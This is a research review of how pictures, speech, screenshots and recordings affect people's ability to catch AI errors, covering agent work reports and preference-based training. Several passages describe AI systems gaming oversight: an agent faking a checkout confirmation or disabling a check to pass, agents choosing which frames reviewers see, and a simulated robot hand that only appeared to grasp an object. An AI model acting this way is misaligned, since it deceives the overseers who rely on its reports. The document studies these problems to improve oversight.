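Two sources that agree are more believable than one if they are independent. Here both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same error about a car's value when assessing the photographs and the mileage. According to Mishra and colleagues, Yousif and colleagues (2019) found that people can treat sources that depend on each other as independent confirmation, even after being told that only independent support should count.

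Participants may have been applying a rule that usually works, since agreement often goes with accuracy outside the laboratory. Nobody told them that it didn't in this study, and they never learned which of their decisions were right.

When an assistant gives its conclusion in a paragraph, a chart and a spoken summary, the three agree in a similar way, because one system produced them all. People might still count them as separate sources. This is a guess, but the car experiment makes it plausible.

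Why people ignored disagreement is less clear. The display included no explanation of what a conflict meant, and the photo-based verdicts tended towards "reasonable", so people may have learned to discount those verdicts. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, telling people what a conflict implies about reliability, and explaining why the verdicts differ instead of explaining each one. Hiding verdicts that agree should prevent false reassurance, at least until users work out that the verdicts agree whenever they aren't shown. These remedies also work only if conflict predicts errors, which a company would have to establish for its own system.

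### Advice in text, speech and charts

An experiment on whether the format of advice affects overreliance would have to give people the same advice in several formats and make some of it wrong. *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* (Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju, 2022) varied the format but used only correct advice. Its 375 participants each rated four claims from fact-checking websites on a scale from 1 (not credible) to 100 (credible). A rating counted as accurate if it fell in the correct quarter of the scale. One group got no AI advice, and the other five saw or heard an AI assessment of each claim with supporting data, such as the number of web articles that agreed with the claim.

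| Form of the AI assessment | Accurate ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 34.1% |
| Charts | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% |
| Charts and text | 49.6% |
| Charts and speech | 55.3% |
| Speech | 55.6% |

Text and speech both helped more than charts, and adding charts to either made little difference. Speech helped more than text, but that difference could be due to chance, since each group had only about 60 people. Charts may have helped less because they gave only the figures and people had to work out the verdict, while the written and spoken versions began by stating it, for example that the system rated the claim somewhat credible.

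Because the AI was always right, these percentages measure how often people agreed with it. Listeners might have agreed with wrong assessments just as readily. Accuracy rose from about 36% on the first claim to 63% on the fourth, but this could mean that people were learning to use the system well or just getting used to agreeing with it. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the verdict, because nobody received a verdict alone.

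Scores on a trust questionnaire did not differ reliably between formats, although people followed advice in some formats much more than in others. Cohn and colleagues had found a similar mismatch with their talking chatbot.

Robbemond and colleagues describe earlier studies that did include wrong outputs, with conflicting results. Yang and colleagues tested several visual explanations of a program that sorts items into categories. All of them raised trust, and they could also persuade people to accept wrong answers. But Alipour and colleagues (2020) studied a system that answers questions about pictures and found that explanations made people's predictions more accurate when the system was wrong. So the effect of visual explanations presumably depends a good deal on what they let people see.

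### Three ways to check an answer

Text-only experiments give a better idea of what helps people catch errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 Americans to check answers, such as where a study took place and what it found, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the last read an AI-written explanation without seeing the article.

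The table's middle columns are calculated from the paper's average accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. The paper does not report them.

| Aid | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Overall accuracy | Seconds per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 91% | 74% | 85.7% | 45.8 |
| Three paragraphs | 84% | 81% | 83.1% | 33.0 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 41% | 80.8% | 25.4 |

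Overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups, so a company that measured only accuracy and speed would probably choose the AI explanation, and its users would miss more than half of the errors. Participants given the AI explanation were as confident in their judgments as the other groups and trusted the AI that had produced the answers more.

People told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with all three aids (d′ between 1.8 and 2.0), although d′ is imprecise when people accept nearly every right answer. The explanation seems mainly to have made people more willing to say "correct". A warning can sometimes fix this, but these people had no article to consult, so a warning would only have made them more suspicious.

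The participants had good reason for trusting the explanations, because their instructions said that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. But the researchers had prompted the model to justify the answer. It sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong instead. The experiment shows the danger of presenting a one-sided justification as a review. A model prompted to look for errors might have helped.

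*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast between explanations and sources. In its experiment, 308 people answered hard factual questions with help from a chatbot. A written explanation raised agreement with the chatbot's right answers from 67% to 78%, and with its wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Links to sources without an explanation raised agreement with right answers to 73% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68%. When the chatbot gave both, agreement with wrong answers was 77%, so adding the explanation undid most of the reduction from the links.

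Most people (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% when people had links and ignored them, though people who click may also be more careful in other ways. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it didn't. In one such explanation, the chatbot claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Contradictions like this might protect people less if the explanation were spoken.

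### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

Some researchers reject the conclusion that explanations mostly make people agree with the AI. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps people decide well to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. For example, if an AI reports only that a maze has a way out, a person has to believe it or solve the maze, but if the AI also draws the route, they can check whether it runs through a wall. Many problems in mathematics and computer science are like this, with solutions that take a very long time to find but are quick to check.

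Most explanations in AI research instead show which features of a case most influenced the system, such as the words that led it to label a hotel review fake. This gives people some information about how the system reached its verdict, but the verdict can be wrong even when it is based on the right words.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. In all five where it did, people and AI together did better than either alone. That happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, after the results were known. It would be more convincing if someone who didn't know the results had classified them.

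Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested the idea more directly in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, in which 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance only in the harder mazes, because checking the AI's explanation there took much less effort than solving the maze. Overreliance was also lower when explanations were easier to follow and when people were paid more for correct answers.

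They conclude that overreliance is often a choice about effort. A simplified version of the trade-off says that checking is worthwhile when

e × B > k

where e is the chance that checking will reveal an error, B is what avoiding that error is worth, and k is the cost of checking. If a check takes effort worth five pence and one answer in four is wrong, then checking pays when avoiding an error is worth more than 20 pence. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, avoiding an error has to be worth £5. So as systems improve, people have less reason to check any single answer, and the errors that remain become more likely to get through.

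This also shows why the claim that people check less when an answer comes with pictures or sound is too general. A picture can make an answer seem more likely to be true, which lowers people's estimate of e, so they check less. But if the picture shows them where to look, it lowers k and they check more.

However, people may not weigh up each case. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them, and recorded which web pages they opened. Of these people, 82 consulted non-AI websites on every question and 63 never did. Whether somebody checked depended far more on the person than on the question, and people who generally trusted chatbots checked less. The stakes were ten pence on every question, which gave people little reason to decide differently from one to the next. Still, if checking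 is mostly a habit, a picture that makes checking easier will mainly help people who were going to check anyway.

People who opened more of these websites did not give better answers, probably because the researchers had picked questions that had misleading search results.

### Which pictures pass the test

The photograph of chilli fails Fok and Weld's test. The chart of the slow cooker's temperature also fails unless the cook can see the measurements behind it. A photograph of a thermometer in the pot would be better, but only if the cook could be sure that it showed the same kind of pot on the same setting.

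A picture can help people check a claim about something visible. If an assistant counts 14 cyclists in a photograph and puts a numbered dot on each, the user can see at once whether a dot is on a lamp post. Finding a cyclist with no dot takes longer, because the user has to search the rest of the photograph. Similarly, if an assistant draws a route through a maze, a line through a wall shows that the route fails, but the maze may have another exit. Marks on an image therefore make it easy to check what the AI found but do little to help people find what it missed. They might even make missed items harder to notice if people look only where the marks are.

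Heatmaps, which are coloured overlays showing which parts of an image most influenced the AI's answer, often don't help people check that answer. If the system calls a bird a crow and the heatmap covers the bird, the user learns that the answer was based on the bird, but this doesn't help them tell a crow from a raven. Fok and Weld list two image-classification studies that used similar heatmaps. In neither study did people working with the AI outperform both people alone and the AI alone.

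It is less clear whether reference pictures help people reject wrong advice. Someone who doubts that a mushroom is edible could compare it with photographs of the species the assistant named. This is a real check if the photographs come from a field guide and the person can see the features that matter. If the assistant generates the picture itself, it may draw a mushroom like the user's, which will match whether or not the name is right. The evidence is unclear even for real photographs. One experiment that Fok and Weld reviewed showed people similar example images alongside the AI's classification, and it was among the three in which the explanations may have added nothing.

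Speech can also make advice easier to check if it points to something the listener can inspect. For example, hearing "Look at the third bolt from the left" makes checking easier for a mechanic with both hands in an engine.

By the same test, the explanations in the car experiment would not be expected to help, because they described how the AI had judged the car, and the buyer already had the photographs and the mileage. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021), whom Mishra and colleagues cite, found that showing people how a model reached its prediction could make them less likely to notice large errors, because they paid attention to the model instead of the case.

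### Doctors reading scans

The argument for worrying about oversight depends on these effects holding for people who know the subject and expect mistakes. Doctors who use AI to read scans are a good test because they are experts, the advice concerns an image, and the explanation is often a mark on that image.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports an experiment in which radiologists decided whether each of 50 chest X-rays showed a lung lesion. Some saw only the AI's assessment, while others also saw a heatmap on the X-ray. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on diseased and healthy patients, was 79.1% without the heatmap and 83.8% with it, a difference of 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups had the same disease detection rate, 90.4%.

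If the detection rate is the share of diseased X-rays that the radiologists flagged, the whole gain came from healthy patients, whose X-rays the radiologists must have cleared about 77% of the time instead of 68%. This is consistent with heatmaps making false alarms easier to dismiss, because a radiologist can look at the coloured patch and see that it is a harmless shadow. Radiologists can tell a lesion from a shadow, so knowing where to look may be all the help they need. A heatmap can therefore pass the verification test for an expert even if it fails for a layperson.

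But the reported averages combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. If the AI was usually right about the healthy patients, the radiologists may simply have followed it more often, as the car buyers did. The heatmap could have improved their average while also making them miss more of the AI's errors. The result is evidence against the idea that added images generally make experts worse at their jobs, but it provides little evidence about overreliance.

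Interviews with radiologists fit the idea that marks help with some errors and not others. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* looked at AI that stages cancer, or grades how far a tumour has spread. One display let radiologists check individual lesions and catch mistakes there, but it didn't let them evaluate how the system got from the lesions to a stage. Their confidence in the system fell when this display exposed an error. Another display, which followed clinical reasoning more closely, won the most trust but took more mental effort. These are radiologists' accounts of their experience, so they can't show how many errors each display would have helped them catch.

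Much of the other medical research measures trust. The systematic review *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* reports that four of seven medical imaging studies linked explanations to higher trust. In one of the seven, about 70% of the pathologists surveyed agreed that highlighted regions had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. These ratings don't show whether doctors also trusted the AI more when it was wrong.

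Doctors may also be reassured when an AI's reasoning agrees with their own, though the evidence for this is weak. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* compared clinicians' reasons for a diagnosis with an AI's. When both had reached the same diagnosis, clinicians trusted the AI slightly more if its reasons overlapped with theirs. The correlation was only 0.087, where 1 is a perfect correlation, so overlap explained almost none of the variation in trust. A doctor's own reasoning is also at least partly independent of the AI, unlike a second verdict from the same model.

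Knowledge seems to help people resist bad advice. Among the car buyers, those who knew more about cars overrode wrong verdicts more often. Mishra and colleagues also cite work on skin cancer by Tschandl and colleagues (2020), in which more detailed AI output helped the less experienced clinicians most. Inexperienced doctors can gain more from good advice but are less able to recognise bad advice, so a hospital that gave detailed displays to its junior staff might see average scores improve most and still have reason to worry about errors.

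Money and time can also affect how carefully people check AI advice. Higher pay reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, and a doctor has much stronger reasons than a few pence to get a diagnosis right. But when a doctor has a long list of scans, every extra minute spent checking one leaves less time for another patient. By the effort account, an expert who looks carefully in a quiet experiment may therefore look less carefully on a busy afternoon, even if the display is the same.

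One remedy is to make people think before they can accept the advice, for instance by delaying it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tried this with people judging food, and Vasconcelos and colleagues report that the approach reduced overreliance but also made people reject more of the right advice. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If doctors react the same way, a hospital that lets its staff choose the display they prefer may end up with one that leads them to miss more errors.

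## Agents that report their work with screenshots and recordings

Someone who gives an AI agent a job and comes back an hour later may have only the agent's own report to go on, whereas a radiologist who doubts a heatmap can look at the X-ray underneath it.

At each step, an agent that uses a browser receives a view of the page, either as a screenshot or as text describing the page's structure, and chooses an action, such as clicking a button or typing in a box. When it finishes, it can return a written summary, a log of every action (often with the agent's reasoning), screenshots, or a recording of the session.

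The log is the most complete of these, but most of it doesn't help a reviewer. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs by web agents. The average run had about 12 steps, and only three of them mattered for checking the answer. The rest were mostly failed clicks, abandoned searches and loading home pages.

### What developers give reviewers

Google (2025) advised developers to "Verify with Artifacts, not logs" in its launch post for Antigravity, a platform for programming with agents. Artifacts are things the agent produces for people to look at, including screenshots and browser recordings. According to Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, the agent gives the reviewer a plan and a task list before it writes any code, then diffs showing the lines it changed, and finally a walkthrough listing the finished features and the results of its own checks. Reviewers can comment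 on an artifact as they would on a shared document, and the agent takes in the comments without stopping.

Cursor, which makes a rival programming tool, added a similar feature in February 2026. Its agents attach videos, screenshots and logs to pull requests, which are proposed code changes awaiting approval. Cursor's *Cloud Agents with Computer Use* says the agent opens the software it has built, clicks through it and records a video "so you can review in seconds". Reviewers can also take over the agent's remote desktop and try the software themselves. By Cursor's count, agents of this kind already produced more than 30% of the code changes it merged into its own product.

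The agent has a lot of control over what the reviewer sees. According to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor iOS doesn't create demo videos*, the agents don't always record a demo, but do so more reliably when asked. In another thread, *Cursor cloud agents do not post their screenshots or videos to PR*, a user complains of agents that report making a video that never appears in the summary. These look like ordinary bugs, but they mean a reviewer can't treat a missing video as a sign that the work went wrong.

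The agent may also have checked the images before a person sees them. AI Engineer, summarising a 2025 conference talk by Antigravity's Kevin Hou, notes that a model can inspect the visible result and revise its work before handing over the recording. This should improve the work. But because the agent will have fixed many of the faults a person could have spotted on the screen, those that remain are more likely to be ones the screen doesn't show.

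### The repaired checkout page

Suppose an online shop's checkout page crashes whenever a customer enters a discount code. An agent reports that it has fixed the bug and attaches a screenshot of a page reading "Thank you for your order".

If the screenshot is genuine, the browser displayed a confirmation page at least once. The reviewer can also see whether the page looks right and whether the total on it includes the discount. The table lists what the reviewer can't determine from the image.

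| Left open | What might be wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Other inputs | The page still crashes on an expired code | Try a range of codes, cards and addresses |
| Stored data | The shop never saved the order, or charged the full price | Look up the order in the database and the charge in the payment provider's test account |
| Side effects | The agent switched off the address check to get through | Read the code diff and run the tests for the rest of the site |
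| Choice of frame | The purchase failed five times before it worked | Read the full log, or repeat the purchase several times |
| Version of the code | The agent took the picture and then edited the page again | Run the submitted code on a clean copy of the site |

Most of these checks would settle the point, but testing can't cover every input. A card that the shop should decline is especially important to test, because an agent could "fix" the page by making it display the confirmation message whatever happens, and the screenshot would look the same as if the page really worked.

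A recording would help with the choice of frame, provided it begins before the first attempt. It wouldn't show the database.

Stored data matters because a run can look successful even when the agent never saved its edits. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built an automated checker and tested it on tasks that an agent had carried out on an Android phone. Using only the phone's interface, the checker reached a verdict on 45% of runs, and 88% of its verdicts were right. When it could also read files and databases, it reached a verdict on 82% of runs, and 95% were right. It wrongly passed three failed runs either way. The main gain was in the share of successful runs it could confirm, which rose from 58% to 88%. A careful reviewer with only pictures might therefore let few errors through but send back a lot of good work.

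Stored data can also expose a failure that looks like a success. In one run, the agent was supposed to record one video but recorded three. Two other automated checkers passed the run, but *VeriCUA* found the extra clips in the phone's storage.

The same system treats the agent's closing message, and any frame from before the action in question, as claims to investigate. By that rule, a frame showing the completed payment form just before the agent clicks "Pay" is evidence of what the agent meant to do, but it can't show that the payment went through.

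*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a checker that starts with the evidence that is easiest to examine. It looks at the last screenshot and a summary of the actions, goes back to earlier frames if it needs them, and then tests the system directly. This order also seems sensible for a person, but it relies on the reviewer knowing when a picture isn't enough.

People have misjudged a machine's work from a picture before. OpenAI's 2017 post *Learning from human preferences* describes a simulated robot hand that moved between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers had to add thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue.

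### The case for pictures

A picture can immediately expose an error in a written report. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 12 employees of a large technology firm used a web agent. One participant, who was ordering a pizza, believed the log when it listed three items added to the cart, but the cart in the browser held only two.

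In another case, from the *HANSEL* study, someone asks for the cheapest student apartment in Detroit, but the agent searches in Highland Park, a different city. The written answer gives only a street address, which looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the area. A view of the search page shows the wrong city at the top.

Pictures are also the natural way to check anything whose appearance matters. Sun, Yu and colleagues describe a design task that required text in the centre of the image, but the finished file had it at the top. Their checker detected the error in a preview frame, while every other checker they tried passed the file.

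Pictures can also take less effort to inspect than a log, which should lead people to check more, according to the effort account. The pizza order is a reason not to expect too much from this. The participant relied on the log's text even though the interface showed the evidence in a browser right next to it.

### How well people judge an agent's work

Much of the evidence on human accuracy comes from researchers who needed people to label agent runs as successes or failures. These annotators usually see nearly the full record of a run. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students reviewed 931 runs by phone agents, using video playback, step-by-step screenshots and the agent's reasoning. Pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on average. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), annotators with the full action history and screenshots agreed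 on 89.2% to 98.6% of runs, depending on the agent.

Agreement was lower in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), where two annotators agreed on 84 of 106 web tasks, or about 79%. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.77 to 0.88 in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*. Web tasks may be harder to judge because it is often unclear what counts as success.

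Two people can also agree and both be wrong, for instance if the same convincing screenshot misled them. Rosset and colleagues have some evidence of this. An expert rejected eight of 30 runs that annotators for *AgentRewardBench* (2025) had labelled successful. Those annotators had seen the reasoning, the action and a screenshot for every step, and had agreed 89.3% of the time. Some of the eight rejections may reflect stricter standards. For example, one task was to find the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, and the agent chose one that showed a mobile phone screenshot.

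Rosset and colleagues then showed their own annotators the verdict and reasoning of an AI checker. The annotators changed 16.6% of their judgments about whether the task had succeeded, nearly all of them from success to failure. An explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong verdict, as the experiments on AI advice found, so the changes don't prove that the first judgments were mistakes. But one annotator's account suggests that some were. In a search for the cheapest used Porsche that met certain conditions, the agent had applied the right filters and the annotator trusted the result, although the screenshots showed a cheaper car. In another task, the annotator had accepted a list of services at some UPS shops because they sounded like things UPS offers, although no screenshot showed them. The annotator said the lesson was to be wary of "rewarding plausibility over verified completion".

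Software also has trouble finding the relevant detail among many screenshots. In *EVIDENT* (2026), AI judges matched human labels on 58% to 72% of runs when they worked from the raw screenshots, and on 89% to 97% when an earlier step had extracted the relevant evidence.

Annotators are paid to be thorough, so ordinary users may do worse. Two small experiments measured how many wrong answers users catch and how long they take. In the last of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people the usual log and screenshots for some tasks, and for other tasks added highlights on the screenshots and a checklist of what the task required. Zhang, Hwang and Nam compared two interfaces. One showed a written answer, source links and a list of steps, and the other added live copies of the pages the agent had used, with the important parts highlighted. Their 14 participants had to supply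 the correct answer if the agent's was wrong, which is harder than rejecting it.

The counts in the table come from the averages and percentages in the two papers.

| | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time | Confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log and screenshots | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 233 s | 4.2 |
| The same, with highlights and checklist | 13 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 221 s | 4.6 |
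| Answer, links and steps | 17 of 28 | 25 of 28 | 168 s | 4.8 |
| The same, with live highlighted pages | 19 of 28 | 27 of 28 | 130 s | 6.1 |

(The times in the last two rows cover only the tasks that people got right.)

People missed between a third and a half of the errors with each of these interfaces. The improved versions saved time and made people more confident, but neither reliably changed their accuracy. In the first experiment, people caught no more errors with the new display's checklist and highlights than with the old display. When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 with the new display and 3.6 with the old, which is the wrong direction for a tool meant to support oversight. However, each average is based on only 11 missed errors, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

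An earlier study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggests why. It tested three ways of summarising a run with annotated screenshots. People caught 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text whose phrases linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, so the tasks could explain the ranking. Several people said they accepted wrong results because the agent's process looked reasonable, and some because there was evidence at all. One wrote that the display had "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". People can apparently be satisfied by a screenshot beside each requirement without asking whether it supports that requirement.

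The live pages in the *HANSEL* study had a different advantage: people could use them. Someone who noticed the wrong city could type in the right one and get the correct listings. In half of the successful checks with live pages, people never left the interface. With the plainer report, they opened an outside browser in 40 of 42 successful checks, often to redo the agent's work. But a researcher was present and had asked them for correct answers. At home, someone with only a written answer might not bother to open a browser, and then the plainer report would do much worse than it did in the study.

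### The experiment nobody seems to have run

None of these studies shows whether pictures make an agent's errors easier or harder to catch than text does, because none showed the same runs to different people as text, as screenshots or as video. Both user experiments added several things at once, and the first included screenshots in both conditions.

Suitable material already exists in *AgentHorizon* (2026). Professional annotators designed pairs of nearly identical computer tasks, where doing one when asked for the other would be a misunderstanding, a harmful side effect or a critical mistake. They carried out both tasks in each pair and kept screenshots, a record of every action and 166 hours of video. A researcher could show reviewers the recording of one task with the instructions for the other. The work would look competent throughout, and the researcher would know exactly what was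 wrong with it. Since people performed the tasks, the researcher would have to write the agent's summary.

Every reviewer would read the same summary. One group would get nothing else, and the others would also get the log, a few screenshots or the full recording. The screenshot group should be split in two, with one group seeing frames that the agent picked to support its summary and the other seeing frames taken at fixed points, such as after every change of page. If reviewers did badly only with the frames the agent picked, the remedy would be to keep the screenshots but stop letting the agent choose them. The researchers would count acceptances of good and bad runs separately, and record how long reviewers spent and what they opened.

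An experiment should include some errors that appear on the screen and some that exist only in files or databases. Screenshots will probably help people catch the visible errors but make them more likely to miss the others, because people who see a tidy confirmation page are less inclined to look up the order. Testing only visible errors would therefore overstate how useful screenshots are.

It would also need far more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in the share of errors caught, each group would have to judge about 350 faulty runs, and more if each person judged several. Zhang, Hwang and Nam had 28 per interface.

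## What happens when human ratings train models that speak and draw

A reviewer who approves a broken checkout page harms one shop. If the company that makes the agent also trains it on such approvals, the mistake can affect every shop that uses the next version. Training on human approval also produced the simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

### From votes to a reward

Training on human preferences has three steps. First, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. The company then trains a reward model, a separate program that scores answers, until its scores predict people's choices. Finally, the company adjusts the AI model to produce answers that score well. It uses the reward model instead of human raters in this last step because the reward model can score far more answers.

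Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by pairwise contests. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(A) − r(B)])

If two answers have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. If one leads by 1, its chance is about 73%. *BaseReward* (2025) uses this formula for a reward model that handles images as well as text. For each pair, the training penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the program gave to the rater's choice. The program can reduce the penalty by giving more reward to features that the chosen answers share.

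The votes don't record why raters chose an answer. If illustrated answers win slightly more often, training rewards the model for adding pictures, whether the pictures informed, pleased or misled the raters.

### How a small preference grows

In a hypothetical example, two answers are equally accurate, but one has a picture that raises its reward by 0.2. Raters would then choose the illustrated answer about 55% of the time. A company would need nearly 800 votes to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference that small.

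In the last step, companies commonly add a penalty for moving away from the original model, so that training doesn't produce strange answers that happen to score well. The strength of this penalty is called β. The best trade-off between reward and penalty is

p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) · exp(reward/β)

where p₀ is the probability that the original model would give the answer and p is the probability after training. For any two answers, training therefore multiplies the odds by exp(difference in reward/β).

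With β = 0.1, the odds of an illustrated answer rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If the original model illustrated 10% of its answers, the trained model would illustrate about 45%, because the odds rise from 1:9 to 7.4:9. With β = 0.2 the share would be 23%, and with β = 0.05 it would be 86%.

This result assumes that the reward model has learned the true size of the raters' preference, that every picture earns the same bonus, and that training reaches the best trade-off, though real training may stop well short of it. The original model must also have illustrated some answers, since multiplying zero by 7.4 gives zero. The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. The 45% is therefore not a forecast, but the example shows that a 55% preference among raters doesn't limit the trained model to adding pictures 55% of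 the time.

### When more pictures do harm

A model can learn to illustrate more of its answers without becoming less truthful. If pictures raise the ratings of right and wrong answers by the same amount, training favours both equally. The share of errors then stays the same, provided the model was already as accurate with pictures as without them.

Pictures can do harm by displacing accuracy. Suppose raters miss so many errors that a wrong answer loses only 0.15 of reward on average. A wrong answer with a picture then gets more reward than a right answer without one. A right answer with a picture would get the most, so this matters only when the model can't easily provide both accuracy and a picture, perhaps because making the picture takes time the model could have spent checking its answer.

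Pictures can also do harm by making raters worse at catching errors. Suppose raters choose a right answer over a wrong one 60% of the time when neither has pictures, but only 55% of the time when both do. A right answer then earns about 0.4 more reward than a wrong one without pictures, and 0.2 more with them. If the original model was wrong 20% of the time, the formula with β = 0.1 leaves errors in about 0.5% of plain answers and 3.3% of illustrated ones, or about seven times as many.

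The same calculation is far too optimistic about accuracy, because it implies that raters who are right 60% of the time can train a model that is almost never wrong. The reward model would have to recognise errors in answers no rater had seen, which takes knowledge of the subject. Recognising a picture takes no such knowledge, so training is likely to instil raters' preference for pictures more completely than their preference for accuracy.

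Comparing answers in pairs may make raters more likely to favor illustrated ones. The truthiness effect appeared only when people saw a mix of illustrated and plain items, and a rater comparing an illustrated answer with a plain one sees such a mix.

### What raters choose

Real preferences for visual answers can be much larger than the invented lead of 0.2. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues (2026) had a Google model answer each question with its own web page, which could include images, maps and interactive tools. On questions sampled from a public site for comparing chatbots, raters preferred the page 82.8% of the time and ordinary formatted text 13.9% of the time. Leaving out ties, that is a reward lead of about 1.8. On a second set of questions, mostly requests for information, raters preferred the page 90.5% of the time.

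These raters may have preferred the pages for more than their looks. The pages had different content from the text, and a page where the user can build a fractal step by step may teach more than a paragraph about fractals. The pages may also have been more accurate, because instructions from an early prototype told the model to verify facts by searching, but preference votes can't show whether they were.

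*Towards a Multimodal Document-grounded Conversational AI System for Education* (Taneja, 2025) reports that 22 people preferred a textbook tutor that answered with text and images, while 4 preferred a text-only version. Many explained that the text and images helped them find the right place in the book and check for made-up statements. A reward model trained on their votes could favor answers with images even when the images don't help people find the source, though that help was part of the reason people preferred them.

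The evidence on speech is easier to interpret because the words or the underlying model can stay the same. Scale, a company that collects human ratings for AI developers, runs a platform where people compare voice assistants during their own conversations. *Voice Showdown* (Gu, Gosai and Siegel, 2026) reports that one model's best voice won 30 percentage points more often than its worst. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 15 listeners compared recordings that differed only in volume. They chose the louder version 61% of the time, counting ties as half, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 0.46. The result shows that turning up the volume can win votes, but it doesn't show that louder answers seem truer, because there were only 12 such pairs and listeners were asked which clip sounded better.

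The closest parallel to the chilli photograph is a study of written answers. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 votes comparing chatbots that search the web. For about 800 conversations, they used an AI system to split the answers into claims and check whether each cited page supported its claim. They then added the number of supporting, irrelevant and contradicting citations to a Bradley-Terry model.

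Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, while contradicting ones had no clear effect. The coefficients apply to standardised differences between the two answers, so an answer that leads by one unit in irrelevant citations wins about 57% of votes, much as in the invented example.

People who don't open the cited page can't tell an irrelevant citation from one that supports the claim, and in the experiment by Kim and colleagues most people never clicked a link. But the votes show only a correlation between citations and preference. People also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations of every kind, so length may explain part of the correlation.

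### AI judges that prefer pictures

Developers can also replace human raters with AI judges, which may have the same bias or a stronger one. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* tested this with reasoning problems that have known answers. In some pairs of responses, one reasoned with images and the other used only text. The table covers pairs in which one response was correct and three people had approved its reasoning, while the other reached a wrong answer.

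| Judge | Chose correctly when the right answer had images | Chose correctly when the right answer was text only | Implied reward for being right | Implied reward for images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80% | 18% | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 40% | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 72% | 1.4 | 0.5 |

The last two columns are rough estimates calculated from the percentages with the Bradley-Terry formula. The right answer's lead is the reward for being right plus the reward for images when it has the images, or the reward for being right minus the reward for images when the wrong answer has them. This assumes that both kinds of pair were equally hard.

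When judging answers, GPT-5 gave more weight to images than to correctness, so a model trained on its verdicts would learn to prefer a wrong answer with images to a correct one without them. Gemini 3 Pro had a much smaller bias, and later judges may be even less biased. The human annotators checked each response separately for correctness, so the test doesn't show which response people would have preferred.

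It is also unclear whether the judges responded to what the images showed or only to the presence of an image. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) separates these two effects by comparing an unnecessary image with a blank one, and researchers could run the same comparison with human raters.

Asking a judge for its reasons may not reveal the problem. Huo and colleagues found that the AI speech judges they tested also favoured louder clips. When they checked one judge's explanations for words such as "loud" and "volume", they found none. The explanations mentioned naturalness and intonation instead.

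### Correcting the votes for style

The usual statistical correction adds a term for style to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−[s(A) − s(B) + γ(f(A) − f(B))])

Here, s is the strength of the model that wrote each answer, f is a measured feature such as length, and γ is how much raters reward that feature. Fitting s and γ to the votes estimates how the models would rank if their answers had the same style.

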